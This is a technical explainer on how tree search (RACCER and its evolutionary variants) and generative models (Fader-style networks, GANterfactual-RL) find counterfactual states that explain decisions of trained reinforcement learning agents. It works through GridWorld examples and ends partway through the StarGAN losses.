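# Tree search and generative models for finding counterfactual states of a trained agent

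## What a counterfactual state is and what makes one useful

A counterfactual state explains one decision of a trained agent by showing a similar situation in which the agent would have decided differently. These agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a task by trial and error, guided by rewards and penalties. Most of them store what they have learned in a neural network. The numbers inside the network do not show a reader why the agent turned left, but comparing two similar situations can. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler et al., 2023) gives an example from the video game Pacman, where an agent takes a long way round to a pill. In a copy of the scene without the nearby ghost, the same agent takes the short way, so the ghost probably explains the detour.

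The idea comes from work on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) gives the example of a refused loan applicant who wants to know what would have to change in the application for the system to approve it. Reinforcement learning has far fewer methods of this kind. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and describes counterfactuals as under-represented in the field.

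Most existing methods fall into two families. Huber and colleagues trained a generative model, a network that produces new states by altering old ones. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) instead tries out actions in the environment and searches the resulting states.

### The GridWorld example

Gajcin and Dusparic tested their method on Stochastic GridWorld, a small game in which an agent has to shoot a dragon on a five-by-five board. The agent can choose UP, DOWN, LEFT, RIGHT, SHOOT or CHOP. A shot kills the dragon only if the two are in the same row or column and every square between them is empty. Trees and walls can stand in the middle column, and CHOP removes one if the agent is right next to it. Moving into an occupied square has no effect. The agent loses 1 point for every action and gains 10 for killing the dragon. The game ends when the dragon dies or time runs out.

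Trees and walls also grow back, whatever the agent does. Gajcin (2025), in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, gives each a 25% chance per time step of regrowing at a specific square of the middle file. These are the game's chance events, so the same action in the same state does not always lead to the same next state.

A state is everything the agent observes at one moment. Gajcin's version of the game describes a state with seven numbers, called features, which are apparently the agent's square, the dragon's square and the contents of each of the five squares in the middle file. A policy, written π, is the rule that maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. Many agents derive their policy from Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy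 afterwards.

Suppose the agent is in the bottom row, in the second column from the left, and the dragon is in the same row, in the fourth column. The agent has just moved down to line up its shot, but in the same time step a wall appeared between them in the middle column. That column has another wall at the top and is otherwise clear. Suppose too that the agent loses 5 points for destroying a wall, as did one of the agents Gajcin trained. The agent now plays UP, returning to its previous position, and an onlooker asks why it chose UP instead of SHOOT.

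The Q-values give one kind of answer. If nothing more grows and later rewards count as much as early ones, UP is worth 6, because the agent loses 1 point for each of three moves around the wall and 1 for the shot, which earns 10. SHOOT is worth 5, because the arrow hits the wall and the agent loses another point before taking the same detour. CHOP is worth 4. The agent picks the action with the largest value, but nothing in the values refers to the wall, so the onlooker still has to guess what they depend on.

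A counterfactual state for the target action SHOOT shows the dependence. In one candidate, the agent has played UP, RIGHT, RIGHT and is directly above the dragon, with the wall still standing. The other candidate is the original board with the wall between the agent and the dragon deleted. A well-trained agent would shoot in both.

### Validity, proximity and sparsity

Huber and colleagues define the task in one line: given an original state s and a target action a′, find a state s′ with π(s′) = a′ while altering s as little as possible. The condition on the action is validity,

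V(s′) = 1 if π(s′) = a′, and 0 otherwise.

An invalid state does not answer the observer's question, even if it looks sensible. For example, if the observer asked about SHOOT but the agent would play LEFT in the state shown, that state explains nothing about shooting.

"As little as possible" needs a measure of distance, and both families have borrowed theirs from work on classifiers. Proximity adds up how far each feature has moved:

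P(s, s′) = 1 − ‖s − s′‖₁,

where ‖s − s′‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between features. Higher is better, and the features need scaling first if the score is to stay between 0 and 1. Sparsity ignores the size of the changes and takes the share of features that changed at all:

S(s, s′) = ‖s − s′‖₀ / n,

where ‖s − s′‖₀ is the number of changed features and n is the number of features. Lower is better. (The wording in *RACCER* speaks of unmodified features, but the formula counts the modified ones.)

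Neither measure accounts for the actions needed to reach a state. Under the seven-feature reading, moving the agent above the dragon changes one feature, and so does deleting the wall, so both candidates have a sparsity of 1/7, about 0.14. A state that differs from the original only in having a tree at the top of the middle file, where the second wall stood, also has a sparsity of 1/7. But to reach it, the agent would need nine actions to climb four squares, chop the wall and walk four squares back, and a tree, not another wall, would have to grow in the gap. Conversely, a single step UP changes two features if a tree grows somewhere during that step.

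Another weakness of proximity is that it depends on how the programmer encoded the state. If the squares are numbered row by row, a step to the right changes the agent's square number by 1 and a step up changes it by 5, although each takes one action.

This hardly matters for a loan application, which does not turn into another application through a chain of moves, but it does matter in reinforcement learning, where actions lead from one state to another. Gajcin's example is a farmer who asks why a system predicts a poor tomato harvest. The answer "Had you planted beans" changes only one feature, but the farmer chose the crop at the start of the season. "Had you watered more yesterday" refers to a more recent choice and better explains how the system evaluates the farmer's current options.

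### Allowed, reachable, likely

In papers on counterfactual states, "believable" can mean any of three things. A state is realistic if the rules of the environment allow it. It is reachable if some sequence of actions leads to it from the original state or from a recent earlier one. It is likely under the policy if the agent would probably take those actions. If the environment simulates its own rules correctly, every state that is likely under the policy is reachable, and every reachable state is realistic. The reverse does not hold. Four possible answers to the onlooker's question illustrate this, each changing one feature of the original state.

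| State shown to the onlooker | Realistic | Reachable from the original state | Likely under this policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent directly above the dragon | yes | yes, in three moves | yes |
| Wall between agent and dragon gone | yes | yes, with one CHOP | no |
| Dragon higher up in the agent's own file | yes | no | no |
| Agent standing inside the wall, next to the dragon | no | no | no |

The state with the dragon in the agent's own file is realistic, because another game could start from it. But it can't be reached in this game, because no action moves the dragon and the only chance events are the growth of trees and walls.

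The state without the wall is reachable, since CHOP would produce it immediately, but this agent is unlikely to reach it because it goes around walls when destroying them carries a high penalty. Gajcin and Dusparic trained a second agent that optimizes only for speed and cuts straight through walls, so the same state is likely for that agent. How likely a state is therefore depends on the agent's policy, whereas its realism can be judged from the environment's rules alone.

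Two studies of the same game can count different states as realistic. In *RACCER*, a GridWorld state counts as realistic if it contains an agent and a dragon and has trees and walls only in the middle column. Taken literally, that test accepts a state in which the agent is inside a wall. Gajcin's later test also requires the agent and the dragon to be present, but it forbids any two objects from sharing a square, so it rejects that state.

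The word "plausible" also has different meanings in different works. Gajcin calls a counterfactual plausible if the agent's own policy, not just any policy, could lead to it. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) uses the word to mean realistic. In its bike-sharing simulation, for example, a plausible state can't have more bikes at a station than the station has room for. A plausibility score from one of these works therefore doesn't measure plausibility as the other defines it.

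How much each property matters depends on what the explanation is for. Gajcin argues that a state the agent could never reach may mislead, an extreme example being a chess position without kings. She also warns about states the agent could reach only through actions it avoids. For example, if a farming system never uses pesticide, telling the farmer that more pesticide would have raised the forecast is true of the crop but does not describe the system. This argument is strong when the user wants to predict what the agent will do next.

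The case for requiring a reachable state is weaker when the user wants to know which part of the scene the agent responded to. Deleting the wall changes only the wall, so it shows more clearly that the wall kept the agent from shooting. Moving the agent changes both its position and its line of fire, and either could explain the different action. Deleting the wall is informative even though the agent would never do it. Realism is harder to give up for either purpose. The network never received an input with the agent inside a wall during training, so its response to one may have little to do with how the agent plays.

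Gajcin's other two requirements are recency and certainty of outcome. By recency, a state is better if it is fewer actions away, partly because psychologists have found that people explain an outcome by mentally undoing the latest events first. By certainty of outcome, the better of two otherwise equal states is the one that chance is less likely to stop the agent from reaching. For example, the route to the square above the dragon crosses the middle file, where a tree may grow just as the agent is about to pass.

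### Looking forward and looking back

Reachability depends on the starting state, and there are two sensible choices. A forward counterfactual is a state at the end of some path from the original state xₙ. It describes what could happen next, for example that the agent will shoot if it goes UP, RIGHT, RIGHT. A backward counterfactual is a state at the end of some path from xₙ₋ₖ, the state k steps before the original, and describes what could have gone differently.

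In the loan case, the forward-looking statement is "if you raise your income, you will get the loan", and the backward-looking one is "had your income been higher, you would have got it". Psychologists call the first a prefactual and only the second a counterfactual. Gajcin cites experiments in which the two led people to reason differently. There is no reason to separate them for classifiers, which have no sequence of steps.

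Whether a state counts as unreachable or unlikely can depend on the starting state, so a claim that it is either one is incomplete without that starting state. From the current board, reaching the board without the wall requires a CHOP that this agent would avoid. But one step earlier, the agent stood a square higher and moved down to line up its shot. If it made the same move again and by chance no wall went up, the result would be the board without the wall, with no unusual action needed. Gajcin deliberately allows such states, which differ from what happened only through chance, because they show how events outside the agent's control affect its decisions.

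### Counting the questions a method answers

The criteria above assess a single answer, but a method may also return no answer. Coverage is the share of questions for which a method returns a counterfactual. A generous count includes every state the method returns, while a strict count includes only the valid ones. If a method receives ten questions and returns ten states, but the agent would choose the target action in only seven of them, its coverage is 100% on the generous count and 70% on the strict one.

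For a search that discards invalid states before it returns anything, the two counts agree. For a generative model they can be far apart, because the model always produces some output. *RACCER* reports the share of counterfactuals generated and their validity separately, so readers have to combine them. Gajcin and colleagues define coverage as the percentage of cases in which a method successfully generated an explanation, so the measure depends on what counts as successful. Their questions are also easier than the onlooker's. Because the bike-sharing task has so many possible actions, they accept any state that changes the agent's action, rather than requiring a particular one. Neither count considers realism, so a method's usable share, the share of questions it answers with a state that is both valid and realistic, can be lower than either.

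Generative models are usually thought to answer more questions than tree search, because a trained network returns a state for every request. Search is thought to give more realistic answers, because every state it returns comes from the environment. The question is whether both claims hold when only valid states count as answers and "realistic" has a single meaning.

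## How tree search finds counterfactual states

RACCER runs sequences of actions in the environment, starting from the original state, and checks what the agent would do in each state it reaches. With six possible actions at each step, there are 6 sequences of one action, 36 of two and 9,330 of up to five. Gajcin and Dusparic allowed sequences of up to 20 actions in their first experiments, which raises the count above four quadrillion. Randomness in the environment adds to the work, because the same sequence can lead to different states.

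RACCER can't try every action sequence, so it scores those it has tried and extends the promising ones. It later uses the same score to choose which state to show the user.

### The loss

The score is a loss, a number that the search should make as small as possible:

L(x, A, a′) = αR(x, A) + βF(x, A) + γS(x, A, a′).

Here x is the original state, A is the sequence of actions and a′ is the target action. The weights α, β and γ set how much each term counts. All three terms run from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

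R is the length of the path, apparently divided by the maximum length allowed. Gajcin and Dusparic call it reachability, but it measures how far away a state is rather than whether the agent can reach it.

F depends on fidelity, which is how likely the agent's policy is to take the actions on the path. This term steers the search away from states that the agent could reach only through actions it is unlikely to take.

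Some agents have only Q-values and no probabilities. For these, RACCER converts the Q-values with a softmax:

p(a | x) = exp Q(x, a) / Σ_b exp Q(x, b),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The results are positive and add up to 1, and an action whose Q-value is 1 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times its probability. RACCER multiplies the probabilities of the actions along the path. That product is the fidelity, and F is one minus the product.

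S depends on stochastic certainty. RACCER returns to the original state, repeats the same actions several times with new chance events, and counts how often the agent would choose the target action at the end. S is the share of repeats in which the agent would not choose it.

Take two invented paths, with a greatest length of 20, all weights at 1 and ten simulations each.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
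| Number of actions | 2 | 1 |
| Probability of each action under the policy | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Simulations that end in the target action | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| R | 2/20 = 0.10 | 1/20 = 0.05 |
| F | 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.80 | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 |
| S | 1 − 9/10 = 0.10 | 1 − 5/10 = 0.50 |
| L | 1.00 | 1.50 |

Path A has the lower loss although it is longer. At this setting, an extra action adds only 0.05 to the loss through R. It usually adds more through F, because each further probability makes the product smaller, so the loss in effect counts length twice.

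S is a rough estimate because it comes from only ten simulations. If a path succeeds 80% of the time, ten simulations will produce between six and ten successes in about 97% of cases, and the loss can vary by up to 0.4 across that range. The search also picks the lowest of many such loss estimates, which favours paths whose loss was underestimated by chance.

### One iteration

RACCER stores its search as a tree. The root is the original state, every other node is a state the search has reached, and every edge is an action. Each iteration adds new nodes below one existing node.

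To choose that node, the search starts at the root and follows one edge after another until it arrives at a node without children. At each node n it takes the action a with the largest value of

W(n, a) + C √( ln N(n) / N(n, a) ).

This is the UCT formula (Upper Confidence Bound applied to Trees). W(n, a) is the average value of the states found so far by taking action a in node n, where a lower loss means a higher value. RACCER also writes this as Q, but it is not the agent's Q-value. N(n) is the number of visits to n, and N(n, a) is the number of times the search took a there. The square root is large for actions that the search has rarely tried, and the constant C sets its weight.

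Suppose the search has visited a node 20 times. It took UP 12 times with an average loss of 1.0, and CHOP twice with an average loss of 1.2. If W is minus the average loss and C is 0.5, UP scores −1.0 + 0.25 = −0.75 and CHOP scores −1.2 + 0.61 = −0.59. The search therefore tries CHOP again, despite its higher average loss. At C = 0.1, it would choose UP.

The formula comes from planning, where a program looks for the action that will earn the most reward. Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning*, proved that UCT is consistent, meaning that its choice approaches the best action as the number of samples grows. The proof covers problems that end after a fixed number of steps or that discount later rewards. This result is less useful for RACCER, which needs to find one good state rather than an action that is good on average. A single good state among many poor ones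 barely changes the average of its branch.

When RACCER reaches a node, it expands the node by taking every available action. In the GridWorld example, the first iteration expands the original board, where the wall separates the agent from the dragon. UP moves the agent one square higher, and CHOP removes the wall. SHOOT, RIGHT and DOWN leave the agent where it is, because the wall or the edge of the board blocks them.

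RACCER handles the random growth of trees and walls by determinisation. It inserts a hidden node for the action between a state and its successors, which are sampled from the possible outcomes. The node for the action UP, for example, might lead to one board with no new tree and another with a tree in the next square on the agent's path. Each sampled board is a fixed state that later iterations can expand.

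The search then computes the loss of each new node. It reads the path length off the tree, takes the Q-values from the agent and runs the simulations for S from the original state. For the target action SHOOT, the child under CHOP scores well on S because the agent will shoot unless something grows back in the gap. All other children of the root get S = 1.

Finally, RACCER passes the new values back up the path to the root and updates the averages on the edges. The next iteration uses these averages, so a good result leads the search back to the same part of the tree.

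S is the only term in the loss that depends on the target action. Until a path succeeds, only path length and fidelity guide the search, so it would grow much the same tree whether the user had asked about SHOOT or LEFT. If the nearest valid state is several moves off the agent's usual route, the loss doesn't guide the search towards that state before the search reaches it.

After the last iteration, RACCER discards every node in which the agent would not choose the target action. It returns the remaining state with the lowest loss, or nothing if no valid state remains. Two boards can come from the same action at the same node and differ only in what grew during that step. They have the same path, so their losses are the same apart from simulation noise. The validity check can separate them if the agent shoots on one board and not on the other. If it shoots on both, the loss does not favor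 the simpler one.

### How far 300 iterations reach

Gajcin and Dusparic ran 300 iterations per question. With six actions, the search creates about 1,800 child nodes if it samples one outcome per action, and runs about 18,000 simulations at ten per node. By comparison, there are 9,330 sequences of up to five actions, the horizon Gajcin used in her thesis.

A much simpler method could also search fairly deep with this budget. Expanding every node level by level takes 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259 iterations to cover all sequences of up to four actions, again with one sampled outcome each. The states that RACCER returned in GridWorld were on average about 2.6 actions away in the first experiments and just under two in the thesis. A level-by-level search could probably have found most of them, so these results are weak evidence that the UCT formula helps.

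Guidance matters more when there are more actions. In the bike-sharing simulation that Gajcin and colleagues used, an action consists of a station to take bikes from, a station to send them to and a number of bikes. Five stations and ten possible quantities give 5 × 5 × 10 = 250 actions. Expanding one node creates at least 250 children, so 300 iterations are barely enough to cover all two-action sequences.

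### Signs that do not match

The published descriptions of RACCER contain some contradictions that a programmer has to resolve before implementing it. In one, the 2023 preprint defines S as one minus the probability of success, but its formula for estimating S from simulations gives the success rate itself. With that formula, path A would get S = 0.9 and a total of 1.8, and the search would prefer path B for its lower total of 1.5, although path B fails half the time. Gajcin and Dusparic's 2024 conference version corrects the formula to one minus the success rate.

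The conference version also repeats another contradiction from the earlier version. Both list the weights α, β and γ as −1, but say that the program should choose the state with the smallest loss. With these weights, path A has a loss of −1.0 and path B has a loss of −1.5, so the program would again choose path B, which is less typical of the agent and less reliable. Gajcin's thesis lists all three weights as 1, which is consistent with minimising the loss.

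But positive weights cause a problem during the search. In all three texts, the values in the tree come from L, and UCT selects the edge with the largest value. If a large L is bad, the search therefore favors the worst branches. Negative weights would fix this but make the final choice wrong. The sensible reading is to use −L inside the tree and L for the final choice, as in the UCT example above.

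The published results suggest that at least the final choice worked as intended. In the 2023 GridWorld test, the returned paths were short and led to the target action in 82% of simulations, which would be unlikely if the program picked the worst valid state. The results are weaker evidence about the sign inside the tree, because even a badly guided search creates all the children of the root in its first iteration, and some valid states are only one action away.

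### Evolving sequences instead of growing a tree

Gajcin gives three reasons for moving on from the tree search. It becomes too slow in large environments, it only searches forward from the original state, and it returns one answer that depends on hand-picked weights. The two paths above show the last problem. A user might care that path B is shorter, but with β and γ at 1, it would rank above path A only if α were greater than 11.

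Two later variants, RACCER-Advance and RACCER-Rewind, replace the tree search with an evolutionary algorithm called NSGA-II (Nondominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II), which repeatedly makes altered copies of a set of candidate solutions and keeps the best. RACCER-Advance searches forward from the original state, as the tree search does, while RACCER-Rewind starts several steps earlier.

Each candidate is a sequence of actions, such as UP, RIGHT, UP. In every generation, the algorithm selects parent sequences and makes new ones from them. For example, it may join the first two actions of UP, RIGHT, UP to the last action of LEFT, UP, RIGHT. This gives UP, RIGHT, RIGHT, the route to the square above the dragon. It may also mutate a sequence by replacing an action at random. The algorithm can try a three-move route without first scoring its first two moves, which a tree search has to do.

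The algorithm runs each sequence ten times in the environment to estimate its fidelity and stochastic certainty. During these runs, it stores every state in which the agent would choose the target action, with the scores of the sequence that led there.

NSGA-II compares the three costs one by one instead of adding them together. One path dominates another if it is at least as good on every cost and better on at least one. Suppose path C has R = 0.15, F = 0.90 and S = 0.50. Path A has 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10, so it dominates C, and no choice of positive weights could make C the better answer. A does not dominate path B, because B is shorter, and B does not dominate A. Of these three, A and B make up the first front, which is the set of paths that no other path dominates.

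Parents and children compete for the same places in the next generation. The algorithm fills these places with the first front, then with the sequences that only the first front dominates, and so on. If only part of the last front fits, the algorithm favours sequences whose scores are far from their neighbours' scores. This rule, based on crowding distance, stops the population from filling with near-copies of one good solution.

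At the end, the program returns the first front of all the valid states it has stored. For the question above, the user would see both A's state and B's. In Gajcin's GridWorld tests, Advance returned an average of 3.2 states per question and Rewind 3.1. In Frozen Lake, a grid game where the agent may fail to move off an icy square, the averages were 9.9 for Advance and 8.3 for Rewind.

Explanations with different costs can still be similar, since two paths of unequal length can lead to almost the same board. Gajcin therefore also measured how much the returned states differed in their features. In GridWorld, Rewind scored 5.28 and Advance only 1.47, although both returned about three states. One likely reason is that Rewind has five past steps in which the trees and walls can turn out differently.

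Gajcin used a population of 24 over 25 generations, so each search tried at most 624 sequences. That is about a third of the nodes the tree search creates in GridWorld, which partly explains why the evolutionary variants run faster. In the bike-sharing test, Gajcin and colleagues used a population of 100 over 24 generations, or at most 2,500 sequences, while 300 iterations of the tree search would create at least 75,000 nodes.

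An evolutionary algorithm searches less, but it does not work outward from the original state, so it can miss a short path that the tree search would find early. In Frozen Lake, Advance's answers were on average 3.1 actions away, compared with 1.9 for the tree search. This comparison is slightly unfair to Advance, because its average includes states that were included in the front for reasons other than a short path. The user also still has to choose settings, which are now the population size and the horizon instead of the weights.

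### Searching the past

Rewind starts k steps before the original state, and Gajcin set k to 5. It penalizes action sequences the same way Advance does, except that distance counts only from the first action that differs from what the agent did. If a five-action sequence repeats the agent's first three actions and changes the fourth, its distance is two. The repeated actions add no distance, so the search favors changes to recent actions.

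This definition doesn't cover one case in the GridWorld example. Rewind can reach the board without the wall by repeating all the agent's own actions, if this time no wall appears. That board is a valid counterfactual, but no action has changed, so there is no first changed action from which to count the distance. Gajcin remarks that a distance of zero would mean the state is the original one. That is true in a forward search, where taking no actions leaves the agent in the original state, but not in a backward search, where repeating the same actions can lead to a different state by chance.

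An earlier method, *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024), treats chance in the past differently. It also uses NSGA-II to vary an agent's last k actions, but it searches for ways to avoid a failure such as a car crash, and it returns the corrected actions rather than a state that explains a decision. Its validity test holds chance fixed, so the new actions must prevent the crash when the other cars behave exactly as they did in the real episode. A separate score measures how often the same actions would prevent it under other conditions.

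The board on which the wall never appeared would fail ACTER's test, because the wall did appear in the real episode. That test suits a user who wants to know what the driver should have done, while Rewind's looser rule is better for finding out what the agent was responding to.

ACTER also has no fidelity term. It looks for a few recent changes that would have prevented the failure, and the behavior of an agent that has just crashed is a poor basis for judging which changes are acceptable. RACCER has to describe the agent's actual behavior, so its results depend heavily on whether its fidelity term measures the right thing.

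### What the fidelity term measures

The term has to balance two requirements. The path should be one that the agent would take, but it has to end in a state where the agent takes a different action from the one it has just taken. Sometimes the agent's plan meets both requirements. In the GridWorld example, the agent goes UP, RIGHT, RIGHT and then shoots, so its usual route leads to a valid state. When the target action is not part of the plan, the path has to leave the usual route unless a chance event changes the situation.

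RACCER's answers score low on fidelity. In the 2023 experiments, the average was 0.21 in GridWorld and 0.40 in Frozen Lake. In the thesis, which uses a different formula for fidelity, none of the three variants scored above 0.32 in any of four environments. Gajcin does not find this surprising, since reaching a counterfactual state often takes actions other than those the agent considers best.

The softmax can also produce low fidelity scores on its own. The agent's Q-values on the GridWorld board were 6 for UP, 5 for SHOOT and 4 for CHOP. On the same assumptions, RIGHT and DOWN are worth 5 each and LEFT is worth 4. The softmax then gives UP a probability of 0.42 and CHOP 0.06. The same calculation gives 0.42 and 0.45 for the two moves to the right. The detour's fidelity is the product of its three move probabilities, 0.42 × 0.42 × 0.45, or about 0.08.

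The formula gives this detour 0.08 and the path that chops the wall 0.06. But the agents in these experiments learned by DQN, and a trained DQN agent normally takes the action with the highest Q-value every time. It would always follow the detour as long as nothing blocked the way, and it would never chop the wall.

With a maximum length of 20, R + F is 1.07 for the detour and 0.99 for CHOP. Chance affects the two about equally, because each fails if something grows in a particular square at the wrong moment. RACCER would therefore probably return the board without the wall, which is the kind of answer the fidelity term should discourage. Likewise, an average of 0.21 does not show that the returned paths were unusual for the agent.

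The explanation also depends on the units of reward. Multiplying all rewards by ten would not change the best action in any state or the agent's behaviour. But it would make the gaps between Q-values ten times larger, so the softmax would give the detour a fidelity above 0.99 and CHOP a fidelity near zero. RACCER would then return the state above the dragon instead.

Agents that learn probabilities directly, such as the bike-sharing agent trained with the PPO algorithm, avoid this problem. For an agent that always takes its highest-valued action, it would be simpler to count the steps on which the path follows the agent's choice. The detour would then score three out of three and CHOP zero out of one.

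Gajcin's thesis keeps the softmax but describes fidelity as the average probability of the actions. This no longer penalizes a path merely for being long, but the average can be fairly high even when one action is very unlikely. A path with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 averages 0.60, although the agent would almost never complete it, while the product is 0.008. The printed formula also adds up the probabilities along a path without dividing by the number of actions, so the detour would score 1.29 on a scale that should end at 1. The verbal description suggests that the division was left out by mistake.

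With the division restored and the thesis's horizon of 5, the detour has a penalty of 1.17 before counting chance, and CHOP has a penalty of 1.14. The two are now so close that one simulation more or less could change which is lower. The detour has much better fidelity under this formula, but each extra action at this horizon adds 0.2 to the penalty instead of 0.05, which cancels that advantage.

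Users can adjust the weight β to suit their question. A high value suits someone who wants to predict the agent's next moves, while someone who only wants to know whether the wall is stopping the shot can set it to zero. RACCER would then choose between the two paths by their length and probability, and would most likely show the board with the wall gone.

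## How generative models produce counterfactual states

RACCER can only show states that it has reached by playing. A generative model does not run the environment, so it can remove a ghost that no action would remove. But the model has to learn from examples what a game state looks like, and it can get this wrong.

Researchers first built such models for Atari games, where the state is a screen image and simpler ways of altering it had not worked well. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) tried a method that searches for small changes to individual pixels, but it returned either the original image or one full of "snow". Other methods replace whole regions of an image. Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019) argued in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* that such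 patches easily break the rules of a game, for example by giving the player a second ship.

### Separating the scene from the action

The 2019 and 2021 papers describe essentially the same design, adapted from an earlier image-editing method, Fader Networks. In that method, one network compresses a picture of a flower into a code that keeps the shape and background but not the color. A second network rebuilds the picture from the code and a color label, so changing the label gives the same flower in a different color. Olson and colleagues use the agent's action in place of the color.

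Their agent is a neural network that outputs a probability for each action. They split it just before its last layer. The part before the split, A, turns a state s into a list of 256 numbers, z = A(s). The last layer, π, turns z into the action probabilities π(z).

An encoder E compresses the image into a code of 16 numbers, and a generator G rebuilds the image from this code and the action probabilities. Training lowers the average of

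L_AE = ‖G(E(s), π(A(s))) − s‖₂²,

which is the squared difference between the rebuilt image and the real one.

With this loss alone, the generator learns to ignore the probabilities, because the code already contains everything it needs. Changing the probabilities would then leave the image as it was. To prevent this, a discriminator D learns to predict the action probabilities from the code, with the loss

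L_D = ‖D(E(s)) − π(A(s))‖₂².

The encoder learns to produce codes that make this prediction impossible. Its additional loss is

L_Adv = −λ H(D(E(s))),

where H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly D spreads its prediction over the actions. With six actions, H is 1.79 if D gives them all the same probability, and 0.28 if it gives one action 95% and the others 1% each. A higher entropy means a lower loss.

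The code therefore has to leave out whatever reveals the action, so that the generator has to get that information from the action probabilities. For example, if the agent shoots whenever an alien is directly overhead, the code should not record whether an alien is there, and a higher probability of shooting should make the generator draw one.

The weight λ sets how strictly this separation applies. A low λ gives a counterfactual image that barely differs from the original, and a very high λ distorts the image. Olson and colleagues used 20 in 2019. In 2021, they used 50 for most agents and 100 for an agent whose counterfactuals would otherwise have shown too little visible change. Because the size of the change depends partly on a setting that the researcher picks by eye, a large change doesn't mean that the agent needed one to choose a different action.

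Generative models can also lose small objects. A bullet in Space Invaders covers so few pixels that leaving it out hardly raises the average error, while tiny errors in the background add up. Olson and colleagues therefore ignored errors of up to about 2 on the 0–255 color scale to focus training on larger ones. Even so, the bullet sometimes disappears from the generated image.

### Moving through the agent's latent space

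The generator produces a counterfactual image from the original code and a new set of action probabilities. Extreme probabilities, such as the seemingly obvious choice of 1 for the target action and 0 for all others, can lead to unrealistic images because the generator was trained on probabilities that the agent actually produced.

Olson and colleagues instead look for a list z close to the agent's own that gives the target action a higher probability. All possible lists of 256 numbers make up the agent's latent space, and each state is a point in it. Real states fill only parts of this space, and the gaps between them are called holes. A network that turns points into images has not been trained on points from holes, so its output for one may be a blur or a mixture of several scenes.

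Olson and colleagues showed this effect in their 2021 paper by training a generator to rebuild images directly from z. The generator reproduced real states accurately, but its images became quite unrealistic after they moved z towards a different action.

To reduce the holes, they added a Wasserstein autoencoder, a pair of networks that translate z into a more compact space and back. Its encoder E_W turns the 256 numbers into 128, scaled so that the list has length 1, and its decoder D_W turns these back into 256. The loss is

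L_WAE = ‖D_W(E_W(z)) − z‖₂² + MMD.

The first term trains the decoder to recover z. MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how far apart two distributions are, and here it makes the codes follow a regular distribution with fewer gaps. As a check, Olson and colleagues had the agent play with each z replaced by its decoded version, and the agent's average score stayed the same.

The search for new probabilities starts at the original state's point in the compact space and looks for the point z_w that minimizes

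‖z_w − E_W(A(s))‖₂² + log(1 − π(D_W(z_w), a′)).

The squared distance keeps the new point close to the original one. The logarithm falls as the probability of the target action a′ rises. The program repeatedly moves the point a small step in the direction that lowers the sum, a procedure called gradient descent.

Each step changes the decoded z and, with it, the last layer's action scores. Suppose an agent has three actions and scores LEFT at 2, RIGHT at 1 and FIRE at 0, which gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the target is RIGHT and a few steps change the scores to 1.4, 1.8 and 0, the probabilities become 0.37, 0.54 and 0.09, and RIGHT becomes the preferred action. The logarithm of one minus RIGHT's probability has fallen by 0.51, so the move is worthwhile if the squared distance is less than 0.51.

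The generator then draws the counterfactual from the original code and the new probabilities:

s′ = G(E(s), π(D_W(z_w*))),

where z_w* is the point at which the search ended.

This procedure can produce an invalid state in two ways. First, the search may stop when the target action has become more likely but is still not the agent's first choice. Second, even if the new probabilities favor the target action, the agent may choose a different action when given the generated image. The generator learned only to reconstruct real images from the agent's action probabilities for those images, and no loss term measures whether the agent would take the target action in an altered one.

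In one unrealistic example from Seaquest, a game in which the player steers a submarine, the generator drew two submarines, although no training image contained more than one. The code and the new probabilities apparently implied different positions for the submarine, and the generator drew one at each. A smoother latent space does not prevent this, because the two inputs can each be ordinary yet form a combination that never occurred in training.

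The autoencoder may also matter less than the design suggests. In another test, Olson and colleagues removed it and edited the action probabilities by hand. They set the target action's probability to 1.01 times that of the chosen action, then rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1. They judged the images to be as good as those from the full method, with a small but meaningful change. This is weak evidence because it rests on their own inspection of sample images.

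The method requires access to the agent's network, because it involves splitting the network, reading z for every training state and calculating how each small change to z affects the action probabilities. Seeing only which actions the agent chose is not enough.

### Translating states from one action to another

Huber and colleagues removed this requirement in GANterfactual-RL. They treat the task like translating photographs of horses into photographs of zebras, where the animal changes and the background stays the same. For an agent, each action defines a domain, the set of all states in which the agent chooses that action:

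A_i = {s ∈ S | π(s) = a_i}.

Here π again denotes the whole policy. To explain why Pacman went left instead of right, the model translates the frame from the LEFT domain into the RIGHT domain.

The translator is StarGAN, which its designers had tuned on photographs of faces. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. StarGAN takes the target domain as an input, so a single generator covers every ordered pair of domains. The five actions in Huber and colleagues' version of Pacman give 20 such pairs.

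The discriminator has two outputs. D_src scores how real an image looks, and D_cls estimates which action the agent would take in it. Training combines three kinds of loss.

The adversarial loss is

L_adv = E[D_src(s)] − E[D_src(G(s, a′))] − λ_gp E[(‖∇D_src(ŝ)‖₂ − 1)²],

where E is an average over the training data and ŝ is a mixture of a real and a generated image. The discriminator learns to make this quantity large by giving real frames high scores and generated frames low ones. The generator learns to make it small, which requires frames that score as highly as real ones. The last term stops the score from changing too steeply between similar images and makes training more stable.

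The domain-classification loss has one version for each network:

L_cls(real) = E[−log D_cls(a | s)],
L_cls(generated) = E[−log D_cls(a′ | G(s, a′))].

The discriminator learns to predict the agent's action in real frames, and the generator learns to produce frames for which the discriminator predicts the target action.

The reconstruction loss sends a frame to the target domain and back:

L_rec = E[‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁].

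If the generator changed the maze walls when producing the counterfactual state, it would have to restore them exactly when reconstructing the original, so leaving them unchanged is safer.

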